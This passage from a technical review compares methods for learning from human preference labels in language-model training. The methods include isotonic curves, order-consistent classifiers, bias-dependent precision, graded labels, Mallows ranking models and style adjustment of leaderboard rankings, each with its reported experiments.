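$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i + s_j)}\big).$$

If the policy favors the winner by 3 in one comparison and the loser by 1 in another, this loss is only 0.13, while DPO's loss on the second comparison alone is 1.31. An upset on a close pair therefore adds little to the loss when the policy strongly favors the winner in the other comparison. The method is based on the idea that any increasing curve puts comparisons in the same order, although the loss itself is still logistic.

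In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible answers per prompt, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As Kallus increased the random bonus, DPO and the ranking method both got worse, though small departures from the logistic curve hurt the ranking method less. The first method's results stayed roughly flat but started out weaker, and the second method did best throughout. With a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 5,000 prompts, the new methods were again more robust than DPO to non-logistic labels, but the ranking method was the most stable of the three. In this experiment, a reward model supplied the utilities and a formula generated the choices, so the results show how the methods perform when the logistic curve is wrong but don't show whether it is wrong for people.

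Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, similarly alternates between fitting scores and fitting a non-decreasing curve, but scores individual competitors instead of policies. The method improved predictions and rankings for football, baseball and tennis. The fitted curve can be flat at 50%, which means treating two competitors as tied when there is too little data to rank them.

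All these methods still assume that one curve applies to every pair. They cannot represent a cycle of preferences or a pair that is unusually hard to compare.

### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, a property they call order consistency, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same choice of best answer. Their main assumption about raters is that they choose the better of two answers at least half the time, and more often as the difference in true reward grows.

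They therefore replace Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier, which predicts whether an answer won its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Because the classifier takes only one answer at a time as input, any standard classification method will work, including decision trees.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Existing reward models, with errors added, supplied the labels in place of human raters. The researchers evaluated each trained reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates. Because the added errors followed the logistic curve exactly, the classifiers' advantage cannot have come from avoiding a wrong curve. It probably comes from how the two methods handle a limited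 number of noisy labels.

In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar. A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, but it is less clear whether people can sensibly say that a poem is better than an unrelated piece of tax advice.

The order of the rewards is enough for picking the best of 500 answers, but not for KL-regularized training. In the running example, the trained policy at $\tau = 1$ is (0.53, 0.29, 0.18). Lowering B's reward from 1 to 0.1 leaves the order unchanged, so A is still the best pick. But the policy becomes (0.64, 0.14, 0.22), so it now gives C, the worst answer, more often than B, the second best.

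### Precision that varies between comparisons

In the experiments on games, a single precision fit badly when some decisions were harder than others. However, Kallus explains that if the precision $\lambda$ can vary freely between comparisons, the labels identify only which answer is better, not the relative sizes of the gaps, except in very simple models. Information about precision therefore has to come from a source other than the labels.

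Response time is one possible signal of a rater's precision, since people in the game experiments took longer over complex decisions and responded less strongly to payoffs in them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that adjusts precision using signals such as clicks and time spent. With text, a slow judgment is ambiguous because the answers may be close in quality or may just be long.

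Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model whether the rater's choice looks like the result of a cognitive bias. One such bias leads people to judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all. The judge model's estimate is a probability $D$, and the precision for that comparison is

$$\lambda = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big).$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets the probability of bias around which a choice's precision drops, and $k$ sets how sharply it drops. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice that is 20% likely to be biased gets a precision of 0.95, and one that is 80% likely gets 0.05.

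The researchers took about 29,000 test questions on cognitive biases and paired an unbiased answer to each with a biased one. They simulated biased raters, instead of using human labels, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and used it to train Mistral-7B, an open language model.

| Model | Unbiased answers on held-out questions |
|---|---|
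| Before preference training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed $\lambda$ | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a bias-dependent $\lambda$ | 67.6% |

Training with a fixed precision again exaggerated the majority in the labels. When 75% of the labels favored the biased answer, the trained model gave almost no unbiased answers. Changing the value of the fixed $\lambda$ made little difference. The bias-dependent method still reached 53.5% with five biased labels for every unbiased one.

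Changing $\lambda$ can overturn a majority here because $D$ depends on which answer the rater chose. In an ordinary choice model it can't, because raters choose the answer with the higher reward more than half of the time at any positive precision. Suppose three labels favor the biased answer and one favors the unbiased answer. If all four have $\lambda = 1$, the best fit puts the biased answer 1.1 points ahead. If the three biased choices get $\lambda = 0.1$ and the unbiased one gets 0.9, the unbiased answer comes out about 1.7 points ahead. In effect, $\lambda$ now measures the judge model's confidence in each label rather than the rater's sensitivity to utility.

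The result therefore depends on how well the judge recognizes each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognized more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\lambda$. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. The judge also needed 20 labeled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to reverse its scores where it was systematically wrong. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. The risk seems small for errors about probability, where there is a right answer, and larger for matters of taste.

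### Graded labels

A rater who finds one answer slightly better has to give the same label as one who finds it far better. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that developers sometimes collect finer grades and then discard them. Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, recorded four degrees of preference, merged the top two and discarded the comparisons in the other two.

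Their alternative is to turn each grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for better, 0.75 for slightly better and 0.5 for a tie. The loss for a comparison is then

$$-Z \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) - (1 - Z)\log \sigma\big(r(y') - r(y)\big).$$

If the labels are only 0 and 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The method keeps the logistic curve and also assumes that the grades, averaged over the population, equal the share of people who prefer $y$.

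If this holds, graded labels are less noisy than binary ones. If 80% of people prefer $y$, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. Graded labels that are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 have the same average but a variance of only 0.06, so an equally precise estimate needs only about three eighths as many labels.

In the experiments, a large reward model supplied the preference rates, and a random procedure turned them into grades constructed to match those rates on average. On a separate benchmark, the accuracy of a small Llama reward model rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact rates gave 81.9%. On data like the training set, the gain was under half a percentage point.

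People may not use grades this way. If all raters find an answer slightly better, 100% of them prefer it, but their average grade is 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Each rater then has to forecast other people's choices, so evidence on what people believe about others becomes relevant. In Zhu and colleagues' games, people acted as if others were much less precise than themselves. Raters who made the same mistake would choose grades too close to a tie.

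Without such an instruction, the grades might show how much each rater cares, which binary labels do not. An average grade of 0.75 gives a reward gap of 1.1, whereas unanimous binary labels would give an infinite one. The reward would then no longer reproduce choice rates, but it might be closer to utility. This would require raters to mean roughly the same thing by "slightly", but the raters in Ziegler and colleagues' trials could not give consistent fine-grained grades.

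### Ranked answers

Raters can also choose the best of several answers, or rank the top few. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train directly on such data instead of breaking it into pairs. The simplest version of their method applies the logit rule to the whole set, so it again handles near-duplicates poorly.

The other version, a Mallows model, does not use utilities. It assumes a correct ranking, and the chance of choosing an answer is multiplied by a constant $\phi$ for each better answer in the set. For three answers, the probabilities are proportional to 1, $\phi$ and $\phi^2$. With $\phi = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, the same as under the logit rule with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at $\lambda = 1$. But if only A and C, the best and worst answers, are on offer, the logit rule predicts that A wins 88% of the time, while the Mallows model predicts 73%, as it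 does for the better answer in any pair.

A constant error rate is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, but assuming one does protect against careless labels. A label that contradicts the current scores by 4 points has about twice the influence of a label on an even pair under Bradley-Terry, but only about a fourteenth under the smoothed Mallows loss. However, a correct label that exposes a large mistake in the scores has just as little influence under the Mallows loss.

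Tang and Feng generated five answers per prompt, had a reward model rank the best two, and trained Llama-3-8B on the results. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Training method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on best and worst answers | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| DPO on all pairs from the top-two ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% |
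| Logit rule, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows model, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Breaking the ranking into pairs gave the worst results, which supports training on the ranking itself. The Mallows model's lead of nearly 13 points over DPO shrinks to less than 1 point after the adjustment for length, so most of the lead seems to come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical problems, the Mallows model won 37.2% of its comparisons and DPO won 32.6%. No people took part in the labeling or the judging, so the experiment is not evidence that human errors follow the Mallows model.

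### Correcting noise and correcting bias

Ye and colleagues separate two reasons why a trained policy falls short of the best one, a wrong choice or reward model and limited data. To address limited data, their method trains an additional, more flexible preference model and uses it to estimate how much the particular answers in the dataset happened to push the reward up or down. It then subtracts this effect and adds back its average over fresh answers from the reference policy, which makes the estimate less variable. But in their theorem, the loss from a wrong model is unchanged.

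Most of the remedies above only handle errors that leave the better answer ahead. If most raters prefer the wrong answer because it uses bold text or is familiar, a more flexible curve only describes that preference more accurately. Kallus's simulated raters are biased in each comparison, but a coin flip decides which answer benefits, so the bias averages out and acts as noise, whereas a fixed liking for bold text does not. Removing such a liking requires information from outside the comparisons, such as that provided by Horter and colleagues' judge.

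Zilinskas and colleagues examine another correction for bias, which works without a judge. It estimates the weight of each feature of form, then drops those terms and ranks the models by their scores alone. The table compares the assumptions of the approaches.

| Approach | Main assumption about labels | Corrects | Labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown curve (Kallus) | One rising curve fits every pair | Noise | Simulated |
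| Classifier (Sun and colleagues) | The better answer wins more often | Noise | Reward model with added errors |
| Graded labels (Liu and colleagues) | Logistic curve; grades are right on average | Noise | Reward model |
| Mallows model (Tang and Feng) | Errors depend on rank alone | Noise | Reward model |
| Bias-dependent $\lambda$ (Horter and colleagues) | A judge can recognize biased choices | Bias | Simulated |
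| Adjusting for form (Zilinskas and colleagues) | Logistic curve; form is not part of quality | Bias | People |

Adjusting for form, with all the features included, moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the website's live ranking in July 2026, turning on a similar adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

But the adjusted rankings did not agree with tests of ability any better than the raw ones. Among 38 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks with enough data, though the differences could all be due to chance. One explanation is that more capable models also organize their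 answers better, so the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the two would take an experiment that varies an answer's presentation but not its content.
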